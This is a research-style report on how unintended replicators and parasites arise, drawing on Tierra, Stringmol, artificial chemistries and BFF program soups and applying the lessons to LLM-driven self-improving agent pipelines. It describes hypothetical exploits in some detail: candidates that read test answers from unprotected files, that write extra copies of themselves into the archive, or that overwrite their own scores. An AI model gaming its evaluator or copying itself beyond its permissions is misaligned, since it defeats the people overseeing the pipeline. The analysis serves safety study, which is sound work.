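# Unintended replicators in automated model-generation pipelines: lessons from digital evolution

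## What a replicator is, and how a model-generation pipeline works

Digital evolution is the study and use of evolutionary processes that run inside a computer and act on programs, robot controllers or other data. Researchers use it to test ideas from biology and to solve engineering problems, and for decades they have seen results that nobody designed. Some programs used other programs' copying code to reproduce, some copied themselves without instruction, and some got full marks on a test without doing the task it was meant to measure.

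AI developers now run similar loops. A model-generation pipeline automatically produces variants of models, agents or programs, scores them, and keeps some as parents of the next variants. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task. If unwanted replicators turned up in simple evolving programs, they might turn up in these pipelines too. How seriously to take this possibility depends on what a replicator is and what a pipeline does at each step.

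### Three conditions for evolution

Evolution requires replication, variation and differences in fitness, but not DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) takes these three requirements from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Replication means that entities leave copies that inherit their features. Variation means that the copies are not all alike, and differences in fitness mean that some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. Fitness here is the expected number of viable offspring that an entity leaves in the next generation. An offspring is viable if it can produce offspring that themselves reproduce.

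The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the conditions their best-known wording in 1970. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this wording wrongly requires fitness itself to be heritable, when only the trait has to be. If tall individuals have more children than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if its tall members have no more children than its short ones.

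Inheritance doesn't have to be exact, either. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than the rest of the parents' generation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), a parent of size 0.75 has three offspring and a parent of size 1 has four. Heritability, the slope of the line relating offspring size to parent size, is only 0.2, and the offspring average 0.85 and 0.9 respectively. Mean size still rises, from 0.875 among the parents to about 0.879 among the offspring.

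A population can meet the separate requirements of fitness and heredity and still not change. Long-legged wolves might have more pups on average, and pups might on average resemble their parents, but the wolves with many pups might not be the ones whose pups resemble them. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, therefore replaces the two requirements with a joint one. The population responds to selection when $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z'_i) > 0$, where $w_i$ is the number of offspring of parent $i$ and $z'_i$ is the average trait of those offspring.

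Ten lines of pseudocode are enough to set all this going:

```
 1  archive = [seed]
 2  score[seed] = evaluate(seed)
 3  while budget remains:
 4      parent = choose(archive, score)    # high scores more often
 5      child = copy(parent)
 6      child = modify(child)
 7      score[child] = evaluate(child)
 8      if keep(child, score):
 9          archive.add(child)
10  return best(archive, score)
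```

Line 5 is copying with inheritance, because the child starts with everything its parent had and keeps most of it after the edit. Line 6 is variation. Lines 4, 7 and 8 create differences in reproductive success, since a variant with a high score is more likely to enter the archive (the store of past variants from which the pipeline draws parents) and, once there, to become a parent. An entry's lineage is the chain of parents behind it. The evaluator is the code that assigns the scores, and it may be a test suite or another model.

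Real systems follow this outline closely. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) find that all existing systems that evolve programs with a language model share a four-stage cycle. They store candidates in a database, choose parents, generate new candidates and evaluate them, then add the new candidates to the database. Many of these systems split the database into "islands", sub-populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

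Such systems differ most from older ones at line 6. Classical evolutionary algorithms changed their candidates at random, whereas here a language model takes the parent as input, reasons about how it works and proposes a deliberate edit. The process can still count as evolution even though the edits are designed, because Godfrey-Smith intentionally leaves randomness out of the conditions. Selection can act on directed variation, although it may then explain less of the result.

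### Selection by score and selection by survival

A horse breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses. Nobody chooses which of Darwin's wolves breed, but those with longer legs catch more prey, avoid starvation and leave more long-legged pups. Both kinds of selection can be run on a computer. An engineer can write a scoring rule, usually called a fitness function, and breed from whatever scores well. A biologist can instead set no target, let programs compete for processor time and memory, and see which ones last.

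In artificial selection, the designers choose a score that determines what the system copies. Natural selection has no score, and whatever copies itself in competition for resources persists. The distinction matters a good deal to someone running a pipeline, because they can inspect and rewrite a score. Godfrey-Smith thinks it has no theoretical importance within biology, and he may well be right.

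The ten-line loop is artificial selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving system, as one that "mimics natural selection", but it is closer to horse breeding because an evaluator, a piece of code typically supplied by the user, gives each program a numerical score.

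Still, a score is not the same thing as fitness, whatever programmers call the function. An entry in the archive leaves offspring at a rate of roughly

$$w = n \times v \times r,$$

where $n$ is the number of times the loop picks it as a parent, $v$ is the share of the resulting children that work well enough to serve as parents themselves, and $r$ is the share of those that the loop keeps. The parent's score acts on $n$, and the children's scores act on $r$. Nothing in the evaluator need measure $v$. Where a separate language model writes the edits, a program that tolerates careless editing has a higher $v$ than a brittle one with the same score. Where the parent is itself an agent that writes the edits, $v$ also depends on how well it makes descendants. (An entry that nobody ever picks has a fitness of zero, even if it sits in the archive for good.)

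This gap is likely to widen as AI systems take over more of the design of their successors. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the traits of later systems will then depend partly on how successfully earlier ones propagated their descendants, although humans will at first still decide which systems receive computing power and hence which lineages grow. Some designs already work without the score. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), agents develop several versions from the same parent and combine the compatible changes into a descendant, without using task results. This fits neither definition well, because the agents use their own judgement to choose which changes to carry forward, with no score or contest for resources.

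Luck can also fill a population with one variant. When each generation is a finite random sample of the last, some variants fail to appear in the sample and vanish, a process that biologists call genetic drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the standard model of drift to AI models that learn from one another. Let $H$ be the probability that two random draws from the population differ. With $n$ draws per generation and no selection, its expected value shrinks as

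$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

At 25 draws per generation, half the variety is gone after about 17 generations. So a takeover, the spread of one replicator through most of a population, is weak evidence of selection in a small population.

### The pipelines in use in 2026

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort self-improving systems by what they change. Some update the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Others leave the weights alone and update the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. Both sorts appear among the pipelines that matter here:

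- In archives of coding agents, an agent edits a copy of its own code, a benchmark scores the child, and earlier agents stay available as parents, as *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) lays out; the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) and the system that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built on it belong here.
- In program evolution, a language model rewrites programs that solve some outside problem, and in AlphaEvolve only top-ranked correct programs return to the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).
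- In evolutionary merging, the pipeline combines the weights of two or more trained models into a child, sometimes with small random changes of the kind that *Model Merging* (2026) describes.
- In training on model output, a "student" model learns from text or predictions that a "teacher" model produced, a practice that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats under the name of distillation.

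Inheritance is plain enough in the agent archives and in program evolution, where a child is its parent's code plus an edit. Merging is closer to sexual reproduction. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) starts from a base model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and describes each specialised version by its difference from that base, the task vector $\tau = \theta - \theta_{\text{base}}$. Two parents then give

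$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\tau_1 + \frac{\omega_2}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\tau_2,$$

with $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ drawn at random, so the same two parents can have different children. The procedure in *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) pairs off a whole population at random, makes one child per pair, evaluates, replaces and repeats.

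Training on output differs from the other methods because the student need not receive any of the teacher's weights. The student inherits behaviour, imperfectly, so the loose notion of inheritance applies, which requires only that the student resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models. This kind of descent is common. Gilestro notes that the model repository Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tuned versions, distillations or merges of a few foundation models, and that in documented cases more than 98% of the data in alignment training (training that shapes a model's conduct) came from models. Many of these lineages arose without anyone intending to run an evolutionary algorithm.

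### What makes a replicator unintended

Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term, defined a replicator as anything in the universe of which copies are made, which includes any photocopied page. He called a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied. This report uses "replicator" in a sense close to that narrower one, to mean a pattern (a program, a model or a trait) that helps cause copies of itself to be made and whose variations are inherited.

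A replicator only has to help make its copies, because hardly anything copies itself unaided. A strand of DNA on a glass slide, for example, does not copy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Godfrey-Smith's distinction between simple reproducers, such as bacteria, which use their own machinery with outside energy and materials, and scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses, which are reproduced by something else. In this report, a parasite is a replicator that depends on copying machinery supplied by another replicator, its host.

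In biology, some genes spread without helping the organisms that carry them, for example by getting into more than their expected share of eggs or sperm. Similarly, an unintended replicator in a computer multiplies because it affects copying or retention, not because it does the task the designers set. This effect must go beyond what its score alone would produce, which distinguishes replicating from cheating to get a high score.

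A pipeline might evolve sorting programs and test them on ten lists. One variant contains no sorting code and reads the ten answers from an unprotected file. This is an evaluator exploit, a way to get a high score without doing the intended task. Line 4 will pick the variant, line 5 will copy it, and before long most of the archive may descend from it. Yet the variant contributes nothing to its own copying except a score. A program that actually sorted the lists and got the same score would leave as many copies. If the designers ran the variant through the evaluator once, outside any loop, it would still exploit the file but leave no copies. It loses its advantage once the designers protect the file and rescore the archive.

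In an archive of agents that write their own successors, one agent's code might contain a useless block with a comment saying that every new version must include it. The agent reads its code, follows the comment and copies the block into its child. The block doesn't raise the agent's score and can't copy itself alone. It is a parasite because it spreads as far as its host does and the comment helps it outlast other useless code. Without the comment it would be a passenger, present by accident and liable to be removed in the next cleanup. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes real parasites that worked more directly. In Tierra, an evolving population of programs from the early 1990s, some programs ran the replication code of others.

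A program can also copy itself directly. For example, a candidate might write ten copies of its own file into the archive folder while the evaluator is running it. It would then become more common in the archive whether or not it sorts well. Someone would have to take away its write access to stop this, because repairing the test would not help.

A practical way to tell these cases apart is to compare entities with equal scores. If one leaves more copies than the others, something other than its score is affecting how often it is copied. The answer-reading program would also be a replicator under Dawkins's broad definition. That usage is reasonable, but it applies one word to both a faulty test and a breach of the copying process, which need different fixes. Some cases involve both problems, such as a program that can overwrite its own entry in the score table, which cheats the evaluator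 and takes control of its own copying in a single step.

### Seeded and unprompted replicators

Many famous digital organisms descend from a seeded ancestor, a hand-written replicator that researchers place in a system at the start. Whole populations have grown from one or two of these ancestors. The language models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) are also replicators by design, and their environment supplies execution, training and sampling, much as a host cell supplies its machinery to a virus. Researchers can use such systems to study how selection affects replicators once they exist, but not to estimate how often self-copying appears where nobody put it.

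A seeded system can still produce something unprompted. Tierra's designer wrote the first self-copying program but not the parasites that followed. Pipelines require the same distinction between what was designed and what arose unprompted. Line 5 provides copying for every candidate, which is all a parasite or a passenger needs. A program that copies itself must also contain or acquire working code to do so, and have permission to run it. Even then, it is hard to establish that the copying was unprompted when a language model writes the candidates, because the public code used to train such models includes many programs that copy themselves.

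## Tierra: parasites that used other programs' copying code

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra to find out whether evolution would start inside a computer if he supplied only a self-copying program and a source of errors. He first planned to run the programs directly in a real machine's memory. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, describes an isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port.

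In October 1989 Ray took the plan to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the artificial-life researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested a safer one. Ray could invent a computer, simulate it in software and run his programs only there, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. Under his original plan, carelessness or sabotage could still have carried the programs to other computers. The Internet Worm, a student's self-copying program, had spread across the network a year earlier, though it could not evolve. If programs could mutate, selection would favour those that were hardest to remove.

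Ray took the advice. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), he argues that programs on a virtual computer are only data to the real machine, and no more of a threat than a word processor's text file. They can't run anywhere else because no real processor uses their instruction set. The virtual computer also let him design a machine language that tolerated mutation better. Nearly any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, and Ray recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993) that most of the Los Alamos group expected mutation to produce only junk. His language had 32 instructions, and none of them contained a numerical address that a mutation could change.

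### How Tierra works

Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. He began each run by putting a single program into it, the 80-instruction seeded ancestor, which does nothing but copy itself:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It obtains a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, a loop that copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
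4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which turns the new block into a separate program with a virtual processor of its own. Then it goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813.

The searches work by template matching. A jump in Tierra specifies its target with a pattern of two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1, rather than with a numerical address as in ordinary machine code. The system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. The ancestor's copy procedure starts with 1100, for example, so the call to it ends in 0011. If there is no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the call fails and counts as an error.

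A program can write only to its own block and to the block that will hold its child. Without such a rule, a population may not last. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* reports that in an earlier system by Steen Rasmussen, programs overwrote their neighbours as they copied themselves, and the populations quickly died. Ray protected memory only against writing, so any program can read and execute another's code, and the nearest 1100 may well be in a neighbouring program.

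Two routines allocate resources. The slicer gives each program's processor a short turn in rotation. Once programs fill about 80% of memory, the reaper starts freeing space by removing the program at the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom and errors move a program up, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. Bits flip at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, and copying adds more errors. The programs evolve by natural selection, since nothing assigns them a score.

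### A parasite from one flipped bit

Ray first ran the system on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop. Descendants of the ancestor filled the soup, and slightly shorter variants began to replace them. Then, according to Levy, a bar on Ray's display showed programs of only 45 instructions multiplying, although Ray thought self-copying needed at least about 60.

A single mutation can produce such a program. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the pattern 1100, which marks the copy procedure. If the instruction's lowest bit flips, the pattern becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures its length as 45 and copies only instructions 0 to 44 into its child. To do so, it must already be using a neighbour's copy procedure, because its own has lost its marker. The child, which Ray named 0045aaa, has no copy procedure.

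When Ray ran 0045aaa with no other kind of program in the soup, its call to the copy procedure found no match and it left no offspring. When the ancestor is present, the call finds its match, 1100, in a nearby host. The parasite's processor then runs the host's copying code on the parasite's own 45 instructions, and control returns to the parasite when the copy is complete. The parasite uses its own processor time, so the host loses nothing directly, but the two compete for memory.

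Failure to reproduce in isolated culture shows that a program depends on others, but that dependence can be mutual. Ray also cut the ancestor by hand into two overlapping pieces, of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could reproduce alone, but together both did, because each supplied code that the other lacked. The program 0045aaa is a parasite because the ancestor reproduces perfectly well without it.

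The parasite gains because it has less to copy. The ratio is 80/45, or about 1.78, which fits the statement in Ray (1996), in *parasites*, that parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts. But this advantage depends on how the slicer shares out time. Ray made each program's slice proportional to its length $s$ raised to a power $p$. Since the work of copying grows roughly in proportion to $s$, the parasite's speed relative to the host is about

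$$\frac{45^{\,p-1}}{80^{\,p-1}} = \left(\frac{80}{45}\right)^{1-p}.$$

When every program gets an equal slice of processor time ($p=0$), the parasite copies itself 1.78 times as fast as its host. The ratio falls to 1.33 at $p=0.5$, and the advantage disappears at $p=1$, where longer programs get proportionally more time. Ray did not plan the parasites, but he ran all the communities whose ecology he studied in detail under settings that favoured small programs.

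### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Parasites and their hosts in Tierra go through the same population cycles that ecologists see in predators and prey. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copy procedure, so their calls fail, and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and so do the parasites. The parasite 0045aaa and the ancestor can coexist this way indefinitely.

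Parasites also seemed to preserve variety. Ray ran a community of 20 host sizes for 30 million instructions with mutation off, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he started the same community with the parasite 0045aaa added, 16 sizes, counting the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. This compares one run of each kind, so the result is only suggestive.

Hosts evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed 0045aaa between two programs of a 79-instruction type, 0079aab, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. In freely evolving runs, 79-instruction programs could dominate for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Levy attributes the immunity to hosts that no longer left their size and location in the processor's registers after copying. A parasite that relied on this record could not determine its own size and location. Then a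 51-instruction descendant of 0045aaa overcame the resistance. It differed from its parent by seven inserted instructions of unknown origin. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against 0079aab, and none could invade.

The next programs to evolve exploited the parasites. Ray called them hyper-parasites, although they can reproduce alone and so are not parasites in the sense used here. His example, 0080gai, differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor enters 0080gai's copy procedure, the procedure jumps to 0080gai's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. 0080gai's code then overwrites the parasite's registers with 0080gai's location and length. The parasite gets one copy of itself, and from then on its processor makes copies of 0080gai. Hyper-parasites therefore take processor time, whereas the parasite 0045aaa only used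 its host's code. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

Once the parasites were gone, the soup filled with closely related programs, and cooperation evolved. A 61-instruction type, 0061acg, could reproduce only next to a similar program, because one of its jumps went to a pattern at the end of its neighbour, and execution then continued into its own beginning. This arrangement allowed shorter patterns and a program 24% smaller than the ancestor, but it also gave a neighbour brief control of the processor. Cheaters only 27 instructions long ended up between the cooperators, where they captured the processor as it passed and used it to copy themselves.

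When Ray turned mutation off to stop evolution, it continued. Some parasites copied so sloppily that they moved pieces of code from one program to another, and this produced new variants. Ray did not know the mechanism but suspected that parasites failed to distinguish the code of living programs from dead or half-copied code. For his ecological experiments, he also had to require offspring to be exact copies.

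### Stringmol and the effect of space

Parasites appeared across runs of Tierra, typically within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop. The Daily Telegraph (1993) reported that his work had been independently verified at Oxford. But repeated runs of Tierra share an ancestor and a machine language, so a different system is a better test of how general the result is.

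Stringmol, from the University of York, differs from Tierra in most details. Its programs are strings of symbols that behave somewhat like molecules. Two strings with well-matched stretches bind, and one runs as a program while the other serves as the template. The hand-written seed, 65 symbols long, copies whatever binds to it in the right place. A Stringmol parasite uses its host's time as well as its host's code, so it burdens the host more than 0045aaa does.

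In *Diversity From a Monoculture*, Hickinbotham, Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in a well-mixed container, where any string can meet any other. Each population held around 350 strings, and each copied symbol had a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing. Every population died out, most often at about 750,000 time steps. The usual cause was a parasite, a mutant that could not copy other strings but was copied by the existing copiers faster than they copied each other. It multiplied until the last copiers decayed, and then it vanished too. A new copier that the parasite couldn't bind to appeared in time in only two trials.

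Selection had been weakening the copiers before any fatal parasite appeared. In each encounter the template gains a copy and the copier gains nothing, so a mutant that is more often the template can sweep through the population. Mutants often did this by binding less strongly to their own kind. Thirty trials ended in a hypercycle, a set of strings that could no longer copy themselves but copied one another. Members of a hypercycle would fail an isolated-culture test, as 0045aaa does.

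*What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) defines parasitism as a relation between two strings. P is parasitic on R if R copies P and P does not copy R. P may copy a third string, in which case it is not a parasite on that string.

They also describe later experiments, by Hickinbotham, Stepney and Paulien Hogeweg, that put the strings on a grid where they could react only with neighbours. Parasites were common in the early stages of these runs too. In runs that survived those stages, spatial patterns formed and prevented extinction, probably because parasites that exhaust the copiers around them die out locally while copiers elsewhere carry on. Replication slowed in these runs even as the populations grew. Some strings evolved reactions that only occupied their partner's time, which the experimenters regard as a response to parasites.

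### Are parasites inevitable?

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that any simple system of replicators will tend towards parasitism. Suppose a replicator has one part that codes for a copying machine and another that the machine recognises. An error can delete some of the first part and leave the second intact. What remains still gets copied, and faster because it is shorter. In test-tube experiments more than 50 years ago, short RNA molecules that had lost their function outcompeted working ones, which *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* calls "survival of the shortest".

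A replicator would be safe if the machine recognised only the complete sequence. While no parasites are around, however, such strict checking has a cost and no benefit, so a laxer variant wins and parasites can get in again. Koonin and colleagues put this into a model. Let $R$ be the number of replicators, $P$ the number of parasites, $q$ the parasite's speed advantage, $d$ the strength of the defence and $\alpha$ its cost to the replicator. With $F$ as the fraction of resources still free and $m$ as a death rate, taken here to be the same for both,

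$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{R^2F}{1+\alpha d} - mR, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{q\,PRF}{1+d} - mP.$$

When the replicators are in balance, $RF = m(1+\alpha d)$. Putting this into the second equation shows that a rare parasite declines only if

$$\frac{1+d}{1+\alpha d} > q.$$

With no defence, the left side is 1, and any parasite with a speed advantage can invade. For example, if $q$ is 1.78, as in Tierra, a defence with $\alpha = 0.1$ needs a strength of about 0.95, while one with $\alpha = 0.5$ needs a strength of about 7. If $\alpha$ is above 0.56, no strength is enough, because the left side cannot exceed $1/\alpha$.

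"Inevitability" is too strong a word. Eric van Nimwegen, one of the paper's published reviewers, accepted the evolutionary reasoning but objected that it couldn't cover every conceivable replicator. He also thought the appeal to thermodynamics was wrong. The three authors defended the thermodynamics but replied that they hadn't claimed their reasoning covered every replicator.

The argument also explains why parasites arise better than it predicts what they do next. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* reports simulations in which genes live together inside cells and a cell needs working genes to grow. Parasites started as 25% of all gene copies and replicated 50% faster than the rest, yet they had almost disappeared after about 16 generations. Some daughter cells inherit fewer parasites by chance, and those cells outgrow the others. So a parasite that wrecks a well-mixed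 population may cycle with its hosts in Tierra, persist on a grid, or disappear when selection acts on whole groups.

### What Ray's design decided in advance

A fair objection is that Ray built in much of what he found, not only the ancestor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that in systems of this type, a program copies only its own description, and the machinery that turns that description into a running program is part of the system's "laws of physics". Ray also chose to let programs execute each other's code. He wrote that the operating system and instruction set determine which relationships between programs are possible, including parasitism.

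Like any seeded system, Tierra can't show how often self-copying arises unprompted. The speed at which its parasites appeared can't serve as an estimate for other systems either, because it depended on open execution, the search distance and the slicer. If each program had been confined to its own memory space, as in the later system Avida, the parasite 0045aaa would have left no offspring. Stringmol doesn't help much here, since it also had a hand-written copier that would work on other strings.

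But nobody wrote a parasite, and letting programs run their neighbours' code does not by itself produce one. When programs could share copying code and shorter programs were rewarded, a single flipped bit was enough to create a parasite. The objection therefore limits Tierra's result to systems where one program can use another's copying code, and an engineer can check for that. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, as Ray noted, the simulator does all the copying, so no candidate carries copying code that another could use. An agent that writes its own successors, however, does carry code that others could use to copy themselves.

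## Random program soups: self-copying without a designed ancestor

Other researchers have left out the seeded ancestor that Ray gave Tierra. They fill a computer with random programs, let the programs act on one another, and see whether any start copying themselves.

### Functions that copy functions

Fontana (1990), in *Functional Self-organization in Complex Systems*, describes an artificial chemistry in which the molecules are functions that take other functions as input. A run starts with about 1,000 random ones. The computer picks two, $f$ and $g$, applies $f$ to $g$ and adds the result to the mixture:

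$$f + g \rightarrow f + g + f(g)$$

It then deletes one function at random to keep the total constant.

The identity function $i$ returns whatever it is given. Applied to itself it returns itself, so the reaction is $i + i \rightarrow 3i$. It is simple enough to appear in most random samples, so nobody has to add it. Fontana's mixtures often passed through long and intricate phases, but they could end with a single self-copying function. Fontana and Buss (1994), in *The Arrival of the Fittest*, repeated the experiment in the lambda calculus, a formal language of functions. Many runs shrank to one self-copying function. Others kept a few functions that copied one another, and these groups usually collapsed to one replicator when the experimenters added random functions.

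To see what else might form, Fontana and Buss banned copying by having the computer discard any collision product identical to either of the functions involved. Groups of functions then formed that maintained themselves and replicated as groups, although no member copied itself. The simplest group they found contains two functions, here called $K$ and $L$, for which $K(K) = L$ and $L(L) = K$, so each function produces the other when applied to itself.

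The identity function may be less dominant than these experiments suggested. In *Self Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) reran the original code 1,000 times without the ban. Many runs ended with only a few distinct functions, but some kept tens or hundreds. They then replaced part of the end state of 50 runs with identity functions. Replacing 90% of the functions destroyed some of these communities, but most survived.

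A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the identity function's share of the mixture, and suppose that every collision gives a product and that no other function ever produces an identity. A collision then adds an identity only when both partners are identities, which has probability $p^2$, while the random deletion removes one with probability of about $p$. The expected change in their number is

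$$p^2 - p = -p(1-p),$$

which is negative unless the takeover is already complete. The identity function copies everything it is applied to, its competitors included, much as Stringmol's copiers did. It needs help from functions that produce it, such as one that returns the identity whatever its input.

Coreworld, a simulated computer memory from the late 1980s, was closer to ordinary software. *Core-evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) reports a run in which two machine instructions, MOV and SPL, came to fill more than a third of the memory. MOV copies an instruction to another address, and SPL starts an additional point of execution. The MOVs copied MOVs and SPLs, and the SPLs kept both running, so the mixture spread without making an exact copy of itself. The run still involved some design, because it began with a hand-written replicator of eight instructions, which soon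 broke down into loops that copied single instructions.

### The BFF soup

In *Computational Life*, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a designed ancestor, filling a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, an extremely small programming language. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or mark the ends of a loop. The other values do nothing when executed but can serve as data. Because instructions and data share one string, a program can rewrite itself as it runs.

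Each round, or epoch, goes as follows:

1. The simulator pairs off the programs at random.
2. It joins each pair end to end into a string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the joined string from the first byte until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters.
4. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes they have undergone.

The simulator has no fitness function and never adds or removes a program, so a program can multiply only by writing itself over its partner. If $S$ is a replicator and $F$ is any other program, the reaction is $S + F \rightarrow 2S$.

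One replicator from these runs is a loop that copies one byte per pass. One pointer reads from left to right while the other writes from right to left, so the copy is reversed. Because the program is a palindrome, the reversed copy is identical to the original.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, the soup changed state within 16,000 epochs, from near-randomness to dominance by replicators. A few runs changed almost immediately.

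### How to detect a takeover

A replicator in BFF is hard to spot by reading programs. It may be much shorter than 64 bytes, or it may work only as part of a group. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore measured the soup as a whole. Their main measure, which they call high-order entropy, is

$$H - \frac{K}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of bytes in the soup. $H$ is the Shannon entropy of single bytes, meaning how unpredictable a byte is to someone who knows only how common each value is. $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would print the whole soup. No method can compute $K$ in general, so they used the size of the soup after compression.

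In a random soup, $H$ is about 8 bits per byte and compression saves nothing, so the difference is close to zero. A soup of only zeros also scores zero, because both terms vanish. But if one string of 64 different bytes fills the soup, $H$ is 6 while the compressed size is tiny, so the score is almost 6. The measure is therefore high when the soup contains many different bytes but repeats the same sequence.

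The other method is modeled on the radioactive tracers used in biology. Each byte enters the soup with a unique label, called a tracer token, that records when and where it entered. When one byte is copied over another, its token replaces the other byte's token. A soup starts with about 8 million tokens. If no replicator takes over, the number falls gradually to about 3 million, where mutations add new tokens as fast as accidental copying removes old ones. If a replicator does take over, the number drops suddenly and a few tokens come to dominate. In the run the researchers traced in detail, this drop coincided with the jump in high-order entropy.

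Tokens also made it possible to trace a takeover backwards. In that run, the first replicator appeared on a single string at about epoch 2,355. It could not tolerate zero bytes, and zeros then spread through the soup. A new family of replicators took over only after that.

To check whether the soups had contained a replicator from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, long enough for an existing replicator to spread. Only three changed state. When they added one hand-written replicator to each soup, 22% changed state. Even a working replicator therefore failed in most runs. Half the time it is the second string in its pair, so the other program's code runs first and may destroy it.

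Mutation was not necessary either. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the long runs changed state. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. Their evidence shows that this process is sufficient. However, all of these experiments recorded only takeovers, so a replicator that appeared and died out would not show up in the results.

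### A language in which none appeared

The choice of language makes a large difference. In a variant of Forth, whose instructions pass values through a stack, a single byte can copy itself to the neighbouring string, and almost every run changed state within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ is at the other extreme. Its only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less, and the shortest replicator the researchers managed to write in it is 60 bytes long. They also devised a variant of SUBLEQ that allows a 25-byte replicator.

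A hand-written replicator placed in either soup often took over quickly. When the soup started out random, no replicator appeared in billions of executions, and the soup stayed almost uniformly random.

Length is the most likely explanation. If all 25 bytes had to be right, a random string would have about one chance in $256^{25}$, or $10^{60}$. The real odds must be better, since some bytes can probably vary and nobody has shown that 25 is the minimum, but they could be many orders of magnitude better and still be too low to expect a match by chance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect that length is not the only factor.

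SUBLEQ can in principle carry out any computation, so computing power alone is not enough to produce replicators. It does not even guarantee that they are possible. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* constructs a cellular automaton (a row of cells that all follow the same local rule) that can run any computation but provably cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication. Its computing elements halt when they come close to one another or enter territory another has marked, so no information passes between them.

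### Random sampling finds replicators too

In July 2026 a group including two of the original researchers revised part of the BFF result. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had developed a test for individual replicators, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. It works in five steps:

1. Put the candidate in the first half of a 128-byte string, fill the second half with random bytes, and run the string.
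2. Move whatever is now in the second half to the first half, add fresh random bytes, and run it again. Continue until there have been five runs.
3. Carry out this whole chain nine times, with different random bytes.
4. Compare the nine final strings. In the first halves, count the positions at which at least three strings match the original program. In the second halves, count the positions at which at least three strings match one another.
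5. Take the smaller count as the score, from 0 to 64. A program that scores 48 or more is a replicator.

The repeated runs check that the copies can themselves make copies, and the random partners check that copying doesn't depend on one particular neighbour. The number of runs is odd so that the test also detects programs that reverse themselves with each copy. The threshold of 48 is fairly arbitrary, but the results change little for any value above about 20.

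The test can produce both false negatives and false positives. It misses a program that copies itself to a shifted position. It can also give a high score to a program that consists almost entirely of two alternating bytes, with a four-byte copier near the front. Each copy shifts the program by two places, which hardly alters the alternating pattern, but eventually the copier wraps around and destroys itself.

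Knierim and colleagues then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding a replicator:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF, with programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with the byte frequencies that BFF produces | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 |
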